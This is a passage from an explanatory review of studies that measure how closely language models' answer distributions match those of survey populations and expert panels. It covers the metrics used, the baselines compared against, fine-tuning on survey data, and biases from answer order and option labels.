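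The newer models trained on human feedback also matched the general public worse than base models did. One reason is that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. A low alignment score can therefore mean that a model's answers lean toward some group or that they vary too little. To separate these faults, the researchers sharpened each ideological group's distribution until its most common answer dominated. The answers of text-davinci-003 resembled the sharpened distributions for liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rate above 99%, far higher than his approval among Democrats.

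Telling a model to answer as a member of a group helped only modestly, and the models still matched some groups better than others. Even this gain is probably overstated, because Santurkar and colleagues tried three prompts and kept, for each question, the one that came closest to the group's real answers. A pollster who didn't yet have those answers couldn't do this. Their results held when they reordered the options, though Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues later found that order and labelling strongly affect models' answers to census questions.

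Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They asked one of Anthropic's models the 2,556 questions in GlobalOpinionQA, which come from Pew's global polls and the World Values Survey. They scored similarity as one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's and a country's answer distributions, averaged over questions. When the prompt named no country, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the answers most similar to those of speakers of those languages.

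The ranking of countries doesn't show that the model matched Americans well. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, the model assigned "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. The ranking also depends partly on how spread out each country's answers are. As in the Mongolian example, a model that spreads its probability almost evenly across the options can match a country with evenly divided opinions by accident. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one option will tend to look closest to countries where most people chose that option.

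Naming a country in the prompt moved the model's answers toward that country's, but sometimes much too far. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable, and 42% said it was acceptable. With no country named, the model assigned 0.8% to "unacceptable". When Durmus and colleagues asked how someone from Russia would answer, it assigned 74% to "unacceptable" and 0.5% to "acceptable". At least 43% of the model's answers would have to change to match the Russian ones. Across all the questions, however, the prompt raised the model's average similarity to Russia.

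### Matching a named group

The studies behind both datasets used token probabilities, which later turned out to understate how well models can predict people's answers. Meister and colleagues asked five models to match the answers of named groups, such as Republicans or women, on three sets of questions. Two were samples of 100 questions each from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. For the third, they had 346 people rate how likely they were to read books from a list of 235, to test less political opinions. Every prompt named the group, and some also gave the group's real answers to the five most similar questions. The table shows the average total variation distance over all three sets and both kinds of prompt.

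| Model | Verbalized percentages | String of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

A uniform guess scored 0.363. GPT-4 therefore did much worse than uniform guessing when the researchers read its token probabilities, and much better when they asked it for percentages. Applying a temperature to the token probabilities reduced the distance to 0.273, so most of the error came from putting too much probability on the most likely answer.

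Meister and colleagues conclude that models can describe a distribution of opinions better than they can produce answers that follow it. The table supports this, but the strings of answers are also at a disadvantage because of sampling error. Even a random sample of 30 people from the right group would have an average distance of 0.115 from the group's true shares. A model could avoid much of this error by deliberately balancing its string, but not if it faithfully imitated random respondents.

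### SimBench and the uniform guess

Hu and colleagues made the uniform guess part of the score itself. Their SimBench benchmark rates a model's distribution Q against the human distribution P and the uniform distribution U by

S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U)).

A perfect match scores 100, a uniform guess scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. On the education question, a uniform guess has a total variation distance of 0.38 from people's answers. Model A's distance is 0.18, so it scores 53. Model B scores 74 and Model C scores 37.

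The formula is undefined when people's answers are uniform, because it divides by zero. Hu and colleagues avoid this by averaging distances over the whole dataset before dividing. A model's score is 100 times one minus the ratio of its average distance to a uniform guess's average distance, so a single evenly divided question can't produce an enormous negative score.

They tested 45 models with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters.

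| Model | SimBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 28.40 |
| OLMo 2 32B (best base model) | 15.90 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | −12.04 |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | −21.36 |

Most of the models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. The score doesn't measure how far a model's predictions are from uniform, so the top score doesn't support Hu and colleagues' inference that even the best model's predictions are closer to a uniform distribution than to people's answers. Model C, for example, scores 37, but its predictions are closer to people's answers (a total variation distance of 0.24) than to uniform (0.38). A score of about 40 means that the model's error is about 40% lower than that of a uniform guess. The remaining error may come from putting too much probability on the wrong answers or from spreading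 it too evenly.

The average also covers much more than opinion polls. Models did best on ordinary survey questions about opinions and attitudes, and worse at predicting choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas. Even the best models often did worse than a uniform guess at predicting how people rate jokes or how many believe in conspiracies. The overall score therefore probably understates how well these models predict opinion polls.

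Larger models scored higher, by a roughly constant amount each time the number of parameters doubled. Reasoning before answering made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.80 to 39.46 when it reasoned first, and the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.77 to 28.99 when it reasoned more. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge and reasoning. More capable models may therefore predict people's answers better, though eight models are weak evidence for how far the trend continues.

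### What instruction tuning changes

Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer, instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as the entropy of people's answers rose, and it disappeared at about 80% of the maximum possible entropy. Above that, the base models did better. The education question, at 75% of its maximum, is just below that point, while the 2019 American split on God and morality, at 99%, is well above it.

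The researchers attribute this to the direction of KL divergence that each kind of training minimises. Base models learn by minimising KL divergence with the data as the first argument. Training on human feedback puts the model first, which lets it concentrate on one highly rated answer and ignore other acceptable ones. A statistical analysis split the overall effect into a gain of 6.46 points and a loss of 1.74 points. The researchers attribute the gain mainly to following instructions better, and the loss came from lower entropy.

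However, Hu and colleagues used different methods for the two kinds of model, so the comparison also reflects the difference in methods. The theory concerns the probabilities with which a model produces its answers, and it has little direct bearing on the percentages that the instruction-tuned models wrote down. The steady relationship with human entropy still shows where each combination of model and method works better.

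### Asking for a distribution or simulating people

A pollster can ask a model to estimate what percentage of a group would give each answer, or have it answer as many individual members of the group. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared these two methods on 84 questions about political issues. The human answers came from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. The researchers divided respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race, giving 1,680 human distributions to predict. They tested only GPT-4o mini, and measured the normalised Wasserstein distance between its predicted distributions and the human ones.

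Asking for the percentages gave a closer match than simulating a member of the group 20 times on 77% of the distributions. Its average distance was about 0.09, which was 0.107 lower than the simulation's. The simulation did worse mainly because the simulated people hardly differed, often giving the same answer all 20 times, and partly because 20 answers is a small sample. The lack of variation helped only when the real group was close to unanimous, because the requested percentages then tended to be too spread out.

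The errors in requested percentages were also more predictable. Gong and colleagues trained a statistical model that used the question's wording, the group and the prompt to predict the distance. It explained about half of the variation in distance on questions it had not seen. A pollster could use these predictions to decide which questions still need human respondents. The same approach failed completely for simulated individuals. The survey data behind all these results came out before GPT-4o mini's training data ends, so the model may have seen some of the survey results.

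In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) made a similar comparison with newer models and two surveys. They used 10 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, and 16 from the World Values Survey, covering 63 countries. For each question, they described about 100 real respondents to each model, one at a time, by characteristics such as age, sex and education. The model gave either one answer or a probability for every option. The table shows the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's combined answers and the population's.

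| Model | US, single answers | US, probabilities | World, single answers | World, probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.090 | 0.011 | 0.382 | 0.046 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.082 | 0.017 | 0.274 | 0.037 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.072 | 0.016 | 0.293 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.056 | 0.023 | 0.232 | 0.130 |

(The last value is unreliable, because 85% of the small Llama model's answers there were invalid.)

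Again, asking for probabilities produced a much closer match. Chen and colleagues describe the US results as "essentially the human distribution", which overstates the match. Their measure runs from 0 to 1, and a prediction of 65–35 when people split 50–50 has a divergence of only 0.017. That is an error of 15 percentage points, which would be a serious failure for a poll.

The single-answer columns also show that a close overall match is weak evidence of a model's knowledge. The smallest model matched the population most closely in both surveys, but on the US questions it was the worst at predicting individuals' answers. It got 50% right, compared with 56 to 59% for the other models.

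### Where simple baselines still win

A uniform guess is an easy baseline because it uses no information about people. Chen and colleagues added a harder one, a lookup table built from half of the survey's respondents. For each person in the other half, it predicts the answers that people with the same characteristics gave in the first half. On the US questions, the table predicted 58.9% of individual answers correctly, and no language model did better. A logistic regression on the same characteristics reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the table was right 38.8% of the time and the best language model 27.7%.

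The table also had the lower log loss, scoring 0.81 on the US questions while the two Claude models scored 0.84. The models' KL divergence from the answers of people with the same characteristics was therefore about 0.03 nats higher than the table's. The gap is small, but it shows that the models added nothing to what the demographic data already provided.

Still, the table contains thousands of real answers to the question being predicted, which a pollster with a new question doesn't have. The comparison shows how much better the models could do with the information in the prompt, and it rules out using them to fill in missing answers to a survey that has already taken place. It doesn't show that a simpler method would be more accurate than the models on a new question.

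*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in shopping decisions. In 2010, 52 young Koreans had said how they would respond to 12 special offers on three brands of instant noodles. The data had never been made public, so the models are unlikely to have trained on them. Ten models received descriptions of the respondents and the offers. The main baseline pools the human answers to all 12 offers and predicts that distribution for every offer.

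| Prediction | Whether to buy (Jensen-Shannon) | Which brand (Jensen-Shannon) | How many packs (Wasserstein) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled human answers | 0.001 | 0.074 | 0.641 |
| Best model for each question | 0.003 | 0.014 | 1.467 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.024 | 0.075 | 1.968 |
| Uniform guess | 0.209 | 0.109 | 4.623 |

No model beat the pooled answers on whether people would buy or how many packs they would choose. Four models predicted a purchase every time but still had a low divergence of 0.025, because people said they would buy in about 95% of cases. On the number of packs, some models came fairly close to the human average, but their answers varied much too little.

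Several models clearly beat the pooled answers on the choice of brand. Moon and colleagues suggest that this is because the link between an offer and a brand is easy to read from the prompt. Another likely reason is that the prompt included each respondent's stated preferences, such as 50% for one brand and 30% for another. The researchers acknowledge that the pooled answers are especially hard to beat on the other two decisions, because the offers changed those decisions only slightly.

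For opinion polls, an older survey can serve as a baseline, as the pooled answers do. A model that predicts answers to a repeated question should at least do better than the last poll. Using Pew's 2019 result on God and morality to predict the one from March 2025 gives a KL divergence of 0.039 nats, compared with 0.072 for a uniform guess.

The newest models in these three studies, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are not among the strongest at the end of 2026, so the gaps may have narrowed. Chen and colleagues did not find that the more capable models in their test beat the lookup table, but they tested only four models, which is limited evidence about later ones.

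### Correcting a model's distributions afterwards

If a model makes the same kind of error on many questions, researchers can correct its answers without changing the model. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sociodemographic Prompting*, collected answer distributions from 15 models on 92 questions from three surveys. They then trained a regression to predict the share of people who choose an option from the probability a model gives it. They predicted each option separately and rescaled the shares to add up to 100%. This improved OpinionQA's alignment score in 95% of the combinations of model, survey and method, by an average of 16.3%. About five human distributions were often enough to train the regression.

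The correction helped the worst predictions most. For Central Africa, it raised the alignment of OLMo 2 7B from 38% to 79%. But it lowered the alignment of Llama 3.2 90B for Australia and New Zealand from 95% to 84%. On OpinionQA, the alignment of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's verbalized percentages stayed at 91.7%.

Much of the gain may come from replacing the model's predictions with a nearly uniform guess. Kambhatla and colleagues report World Values Survey results for five models and three methods with no group named in the prompt. In nine of these 15 cases, the corrected alignment is exactly 80.3%, regardless of the score before correction. The regression probably gave the model's predictions no weight and predicted the same share for every option, which becomes a uniform distribution after rescaling. If so, a uniform guess would have scored higher than the uncorrected percentages of four of the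 five models, which scored between 65% and 75%. This would also explain why five examples were enough and why the choice of model hardly mattered after the correction.

### Training on survey results

Researchers can instead train the model on the shares of people who chose each option. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset called SubPOP for this purpose. Its training set has 3,229 Pew questions with the answers of 22 groups of Americans. Each prompt contains a question and the name of a group, and training reduces the people-first KL divergence between the group's shares and the model's probabilities for the option letters.

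The trained models were tested on OpinionQA, whose polls were kept out of the training data, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table shows average Wasserstein distances.

| Prediction | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3 70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Mistral 7B, trained on SubPOP | 0.096 | 0.115 |
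| Llama 3 70B, trained on SubPOP | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The last row is an estimate of the noise floor, which the researchers obtained by repeatedly resampling the original respondents. On OpinionQA, Llama 3 70B closed 27% of the gap between a uniform guess and this floor with prompting alone, and 57% with training. Training also nearly erased the larger model's advantage on this dataset. The improvement carried over to new topics and to another survey organisation, which is the strongest evidence so far that models can learn to predict the answers to new poll questions.

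Suh and colleagues also tested Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines models trained on texts from different communities. It predicted the most common answer better than prompting, with an error rate of 56% compared with 73%. But its Wasserstein distance on OpinionQA was 0.285, much worse than that of a uniform guess. Training a model to predict the most common answer can therefore make its predicted distribution less accurate.

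More data would probably help, but slowly. Training on a quarter of SubPOP gave 72 to 78% of the improvement from the whole dataset. Suh and colleagues measured this trend over only a fourfold range of dataset sizes. By extending it, they estimate that Mistral 7B would reach 0.07 with 25 times as much data. That would take about 80,000 poll questions at the current number of groups per question.

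In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on the results of global surveys by country. Their method adjusts the probabilities of the answer's first token to reduce their divergence from the real share of people who chose each answer. It did substantially better than prompting, including on countries and a survey that were not in the training data, but even their best models struggled, especially with new questions.

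The benefit of training on human data depends on the kind of data. Hu and colleagues tested Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on a large collection of psychology experiments. Centaur scored 8.54 on SimBench, better than the base model but well below the ordinary instruction-tuned version, which scored 16.56.

Jo trained a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, using cross-entropy, which has the same effect here as people-first KL. On OpinionQA, the model's average Wasserstein distance was 0.22 before any correction. Applying one temperature to all questions lowered it to 0.17, and training lowered it to 0.13 on questions left out of training. Choosing the best temperature for each question lowered it to 0.11, but this requires knowing the human answers in advance.

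A high enough temperature makes any distribution nearly uniform, so the best single temperature should score about as well as a uniform guess, or better. A uniform guess scored 0.178 on Suh and colleagues' selection of OpinionQA questions, so the fall to 0.17 may be due almost entirely to flattening the model's distribution. The further fall to 0.13 shows that the model learned something about how people answer. However, Jo divided the questions at random, so the unseen questions came from the same polls as the training ones, which makes the test easier than the one for SubPOP. In a separate experiment, Jo trained the model on one topic at a time, such as religion or the environment, and the match improved on nearly every other topic as well.

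After training on the polls, the model became less accurate on almost all of the 15 general-knowledge test subjects that Jo reports, perhaps because the test also uses lettered options. Its free-form answers did not noticeably change. Jo also trained the model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, where contestants guess how 100 people answered a survey question. This improved the model's general knowledge, but when Jo asked it for a joke, it consistently stopped before the punchline.

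## Comparisons with panels of experts

An expert panel often has between five and 25 members, compared with thousands of respondents in an opinion poll, so chance contributes more to a model's divergence from a panel. The panel's questions may also have a correct answer that some members miss, which makes it less clear that the model should match the panel at all.

### Why experts disagree

In *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), five emergency physicians rated each case for how urgently the person needed care, on four levels from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. On the 217 cases where the physicians disagreed most, 12 models gave five answers each. The models' average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the physicians ranged from 0.245 to 0.327 nats.

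Much of this divergence could be noise. If physicians in general were spread evenly over three of the levels, five answers from a perfect model would still diverge from five physicians' ratings by about 0.14 nats on average, or about 0.20 if physicians were spread evenly over all four. Physicians could split a vote between adjacent levels, which lowers these averages a little. The researchers also chose these cases because the five ratings disagreed, so five new physicians would probably disagree less.

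The models also had a bias that noise can't explain. When Linzmayer and colleagues pooled 15 answers from three leading models, the divergence fell to 0.191, but the answers leaned toward more urgent care by about a third of a level.

Experts can disagree because they hold different values, make mistakes or lack information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a model's medical answer met a given criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

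Consistent differences in strictness between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. This doesn't rule out differences in values, because a physician who cares more about patients' wishes may be stricter on some cases and more lenient on others. Having the same physicians judge the same cases twice would help separate stable views from occasional mistakes. Writing cases that medical facts can't settle could also help.

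### Fifty clinical dilemmas

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) uses the second approach, with a benchmark called ValuePrism. Each of its 50 cases offers two medically reasonable recommendations that favour different values, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. Physicians reviewed 110 candidate cases and rejected 60, often because clinical evidence would decide them. Twenty-five US physicians then chose one recommendation per case. Twelve models answered each case ten times at temperature 1, with instructions to act as an experienced physician advising a patient.

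The median entropy of the physicians' answers was 0.855 bits, which corresponds to a split of 18 to 7. The median was zero for 11 of the 12 models, so each of these models gave the same recommendation every time on at least half of the cases. The models' answers also varied no more on the cases that divided physicians. The correlation between a model's entropy and the physicians' averaged −0.005 and ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

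The forced choice doesn't explain this consistency, since about 99% of replies still recommended one option when the researchers removed the instruction to choose. But they always asked for a recommendation rather than an estimate of how physicians would split. Meister and colleagues found that models describe distributions better than they sample from them, so these models' estimates may match physicians' disagreement more closely than their repeated answers do.

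Chandak and colleagues also inferred which values each model and physician put first. The four values were autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing the patient good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (fairness to everyone affected). Each recommendation has a label of +1 if it promotes a value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Let Δᵥ be the first recommendation's label for value v minus the second's, and p the probability of choosing the first. A logistic regression finds the weights wᵥ that best fit the choices:

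ln(p/(1 − p)) = Σ wᵥΔᵥ.

A softmax then turns the weights into shares that add up to 100%. The table shows some of these value profiles and their Jensen-Shannon divergence from the pooled physicians' profile.

| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice | Divergence (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians, pooled | 44% | 29% | 15% | 13% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 36% | 22% | 11% | 0.02 |
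| GLM 4.6 | 11% | 52% | 15% | 22% | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 68% | 12% | 14% | 0.18 |
| Physician with the highest autonomy share | 81% | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0.11 |

### Using the other experts as a scale

To interpret these divergences, the researchers measured how far each physician was from the rest of the panel. They fitted a profile to the other physicians' answers and computed the left-out physician's divergence from it. Including that physician's answers would have pulled the profile closer to them. Repeating the procedure on 10,000 resampled panels gave a median divergence of 0.053 bits and a 95th percentile of 0.147 bits. Eight of the 12 models were below the 95th percentile, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro were above it.

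A model can have zero entropy and still fall within the physicians' range, because entropy describes repeated answers to one case, while a value profile describes choices across all 50 cases. A physician with settled views might also give the same answer every time and have priorities similar to those of colleagues. The panel's entropy comes from differences between 25 people, whereas the leave-one-out comparison treats each model as a single person.

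Still, the models were farther from the pool than physicians typically are. If the 12 models resembled physicians drawn from this panel, about six should be closer to the pool than the median physician and perhaps one should be beyond the 95th percentile. Instead, two were closer than the median and four were beyond the 95th percentile.

Jensen-Shannon divergence also hides the fact that all the models differ from the physicians in the same direction. Every model gave autonomy less weight than the pooled physicians did, and six gave it less weight than any of the 25 physicians. Because the divergence ignores direction, physicians who strongly favour autonomy widen the physicians' range of divergences, and models that give autonomy little weight can then fall within that range. In the table, GLM 4.6 and the physician with an 81% autonomy share are equally far from the pool, but on opposite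 sides.

The profiles are less certain than the distances. When the researchers refitted them with a second set of value labels, the top value stayed the same for only six of the 12 language models, but the order of the models by distance from the physicians changed little. Another statistical model identified the same four outliers and gave four more language models a probability above 85% of being outside the physicians' range. It probably exaggerates how distinctive the language models are, since it treats ten nearly identical answers as independent evidence. The result also depends on the model version. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested later, had a divergence of 0.141, just inside the range.

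The leave-one-out range shows whether a model resembles one member of the panel. A harder test is whether the model could replace the whole panel, and the right baseline for that test is a second panel.

Comparing a model's rate of agreement with experts to the experts' rate of agreement with each other can also mislead. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested models as graders of answers to medical cases. On three of five tasks, the best model agreed with physicians at least as often as they agreed with each other, for example 82% against 77%. On the other two it agreed less often, at worst 84% against 95%. But a model can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other without reproducing any of their disagreement. If 80% of physicians choose one answer and the rest choose another, two random physicians agree 68% of the time, while a model that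 always gives the majority answer agrees with a random physician 80% of the time.

### Why two measures disagreed about security experts

*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* compared six models with 20 practitioners from security operations centres, which monitor organisations' networks for attacks. Each model generated answers for a simulated group of 20. The models looked close to the practitioners when scored with Jensen-Shannon divergence, as 1 − JS, but most looked far from them when scored with chi-square divergence, as 1/(1 + χ²).

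An invented example with 20 people shows how this can happen. The people split 14, 5 and 1 over three options, and a model splits 50%, 25% and 25%. The model's Jensen-Shannon score is 0.96 (with the divergence in nats), but its chi-square score is only 0.54. The study's chi-square formula divides each squared gap by the human share, so the last option, which one person chose, contributes 0.80 of the total divergence of 0.86. If that person had chosen the first option, the chi-square divergence would be infinite and the score zero, while the Jensen-Shannon score would still be 0.90.

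The study attributes the contrast to models giving too much probability to options that practitioners rarely chose, which fits the chi-square formula. But the scores also have different scales. For small gaps, Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) in nats is about one eighth of chi-square, so 1 − JS falls about one eighth as fast as the chi-square score, even when no option is rare. Two distributions with no answers in common still score 0.31 on 1 − JS.

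A high score on that scale is therefore weak evidence of a close match, and the chi-square score can depend heavily on one practitioner's answer. The study's comparison with annual industry surveys from 2017 to 2025 is more informative. The models matched practitioners poorly in every year, even by Jensen-Shannon divergence, and did not follow changes in practitioners' answers.

### Why simulated experts vary too little

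In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) told GPT-5.4 to answer as the chief financial officer (CFO) of a particular company on a particular date and rate optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. They then compared its scores with 6,075 answers from real CFOs between 2002 and 2025.

| Standard deviation | Model | CFOs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All answers together | 16.2 | 17.6 |
| Within a quarter, on average | 12.3 | 16.5 |
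| Quarterly averages | 9.5 | 6.7 |

Within a quarter, the simulated CFOs' answers varied about 25% less than those of real CFOs. Pooling all the years hides most of this gap because the model's average answer moved too much from quarter to quarter, which made up for the missing spread.

Most of the variation within quarters came from the CFOs' own earlier answers, which Graham and colleagues included in the prompt when they had them. With this history, the spread of the model's answers was 90% of the spread of the CFOs' real answers. For CFOs answering for the first time, it was 26%, even though the prompt described the company and the model could search the web. A researcher simulating a new panel would have no earlier answers to supply.

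However, low spread is not necessarily a fault in a forecast. The model's scores explained about 10% of the variation in first-time CFOs' answers. Forecasts that explain 10% of the variation have the smallest average squared error when their standard deviation is √0.10, or 32%, of the real answers' standard deviation. The model's 26% is close to this, though the comparison is approximate because the 10% covers all quarters together. The best forecasts for individual CFOs therefore vary too little to form a realistic panel. To simulate one, a researcher would have to draw each answer from a predicted distribution instead of using the best guess.

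*Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) used GPT-3.5, now an old model, to simulate 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science who had rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 to 100. The average simulated ratings differed from the real ones by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. But the simulated ratings followed a bell curve, while the real ones were often spread evenly or concentrated at one end. The simulated standard deviations were too small by 14.7 points for physicists and 12.2 for philosophers.

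Pizzochero and Dellaferrera consider the two populations very similar partly because the ranges of one standard deviation around their averages overlap. This test is weak when people disagree widely, because a wide human range includes almost any average.

Describing individual experts in the prompt may add little variety. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), four models labelled 825 utterances, either in the role of one of two experts or with no particular role. The study measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.68 to 0.90 between the same model's labels in different roles, and 0.48 to 0.64 between different models playing the same expert. Changing the model therefore affected the labels more than changing the role did.

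### Matching experts or being right

A researcher piloting a survey of experts needs a model that reproduces their disagreement, including their mistakes, but someone asking for advice on a factual question is better off with the best-supported answer. On one task in *EconCausal* (2025), a benchmark of economic reasoning, three economists got 23.3% of their 30 answers right, while closed-source models averaged 50.3%. Thirty answers are weak evidence about economists in general, but a model that matched these three would have to be wrong more often than the closed-source models were.

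When a question has a correct answer, the share of experts who choose an option also differs from the probability that it is correct. Suppose a question has two equally plausible answers, and each of five physicians is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. If they split 4–1, the probability that the majority is right is about 98%. A model that matches the panel would assign the majority's answer 80%, so its KL divergence from the panel would be zero, but its confidence would be far too low. If the physicians tend to make the same mistakes, the probability is lower than 98%, and even a unanimous panel may not justify much confidence.

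The panel's median rating is also not always correct. Linzmayer and colleagues had a physician review 20 of the cases on which the panel disagreed most. The physician agreed with the panel's median rating on six cases and, on ten, with the rating GPT-5.4 gave after being shown the panel's ratings. This is only one physician's opinion, but it suggests that neither rating is reliably correct on such cases. When experts disagree because information is missing, a model should usually ask for that information instead of reproducing the range of their answers.

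The case for reflecting disagreement is strongest when the disagreement comes from values. Chandak and colleagues warn that a widely used model would give many patients advice based on the same priorities, without the second opinions available from other physicians. The models' value profiles differed from one another about as much as the physicians' did, but this variety doesn't help a patient who consults only one model. The average divergence between pairs was 0.100 bits for models and 0.114 bits for physicians.

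This is a good argument against relying on one fixed set of priorities, but a weak one for making a model's recommendations match the panel's shares. To match an 18–7 split, a model would have to pick 28% of patients in identical situations at random and give them the opposite advice. It would be more useful to explain the values on each side and ask which matter most to the patient. The models already mentioned, on average, 86% of the relevant values on each side of a dilemma. A model could also estimate how physicians would split, and researchers could check that estimate with KL divergence. Patients with the same situation and priorities would still get the same advice.

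## Experiments that change the prompt, the answer order or the analysis

Researchers typically compare a model with a population using one wording for each question, one order of the options and one way of obtaining the model's answers. If the score changes when they vary these choices, it partly reflects the design of the test. For some models and methods, this effect is larger than the differences between countries.

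### Census questions with the options shuffled

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) used 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. The questions cover personal facts such as sex, health insurance and income, and the 2019 data include answers from about 3.2 million people. The researchers tested 43 models, from a 110-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to GPT-4. They read the probabilities that the models assigned to the answer letters, as Santurkar and colleagues had done for OpinionQA.

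With the options in the census's own order, the models' answers hardly depended on the question. Most people answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months, while answers about sex split almost evenly, but each base model's answers had similar entropy on both questions. Entropy varied far more between models than between questions, and tended to rise with model size.

To find the reason, the researchers put the options in many orders while keeping the letters A, B, C in sequence. A model that responded only to the content of the options would choose each letter equally often. But every model had a substantial bias involving the letter A, and models with a few billion parameters or fewer tended to choose the same letter whatever the order. Reversing the options for the question on sex could therefore change GPT-2's answers from mostly male to mostly female. The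 bias was about as strong in instruction-tuned models as in base models.

A was also the first option listed in this test, so the researchers shuffled letters and positions independently for several families of open models. Both affected the answers, though letter bias was more common. Position bias shrank more as models grew. When "I" replaced "B" as a label, small models chose "I" more often than "A", which supports the researchers' guess that models tend to choose letters that often begin English sentences. Labels with similar frequencies, such as R, S and N, weakened the letter bias somewhat but strengthened the position bias.

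### Answers close to a uniform guess

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed these biases by averaging each model's answers over the different orders. The averaged answers of base models were nearly uniform on every question, whatever the model's size.

Averaging over both answer orders cancels a preference for a letter, but it can also dilute a real preference for an answer. Suppose a model picks A 80% of the time, whatever A stands for, and says yes in 90% of the remaining cases. Averaged over both orders, it says yes 58% of the time. Nearly uniform averages therefore show that the content of the options had little influence on the letter probabilities, but the model may still have some information about the population.

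The researchers then computed the KL divergence between each model's answers and those of the US population and each of the 50 states, with the model's distribution as the first argument. On average across questions, the models' answers were closer to a uniform distribution than to any of these populations. The base models' answers were practically uniform, so they matched the census about as well as a uniform distribution would.

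The same conclusion doesn't follow for models whose answers are less flat. In the education example, Model A's answers have a KL divergence of 0.106 nats from a uniform distribution and 0.117 from people's answers, so they are slightly closer to uniform. But a uniform guess has a divergence of 0.474 from people's answers, about four times Model A's.

The entropy of instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question than that of base models' answers, but it generally stayed above the census's. Instruction tuning clearly reduced the divergence from the census only in models with roughly 70 billion parameters or more. GPT-4 came closest to the census, yet its answers were nearer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions. As with Model A, its answers may still have been closer to the census than a uniform guess was on many of the other 19.

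The paper gives the divergence from uniform as k × (1 − H), where H is entropy as a fraction of its maximum, but the first factor should be ln k. On the education question, the printed formula would give 1.03 nats instead of 0.356.

In another experiment, each model answered all 25 questions in sequence, with a summary of its earlier answers in the prompt. For every model, a classifier given whole questionnaires could tell synthetic respondents from real ones more than 90% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time, so this accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least 2 × 0.90 − 1 = 0.80 between the two sets of questionnaires (the paper gives a value above 0.9).

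### Why evenly divided groups look best represented

As with Mongolia in the World Values Survey, a model with nearly uniform answers will seem to represent whichever group is most evenly divided. Suppose that 45% of students and 85% of retirees support a policy. The table shows the KL divergence of three hypothetical models from each group, with the model's distribution as the first argument.

| Model's share of "yes" | From students (nats) | From retirees (nats) |
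| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.005 | 0.337 |
| 60% | 0.045 | 0.183 |
| 70% | 0.127 | 0.072 |

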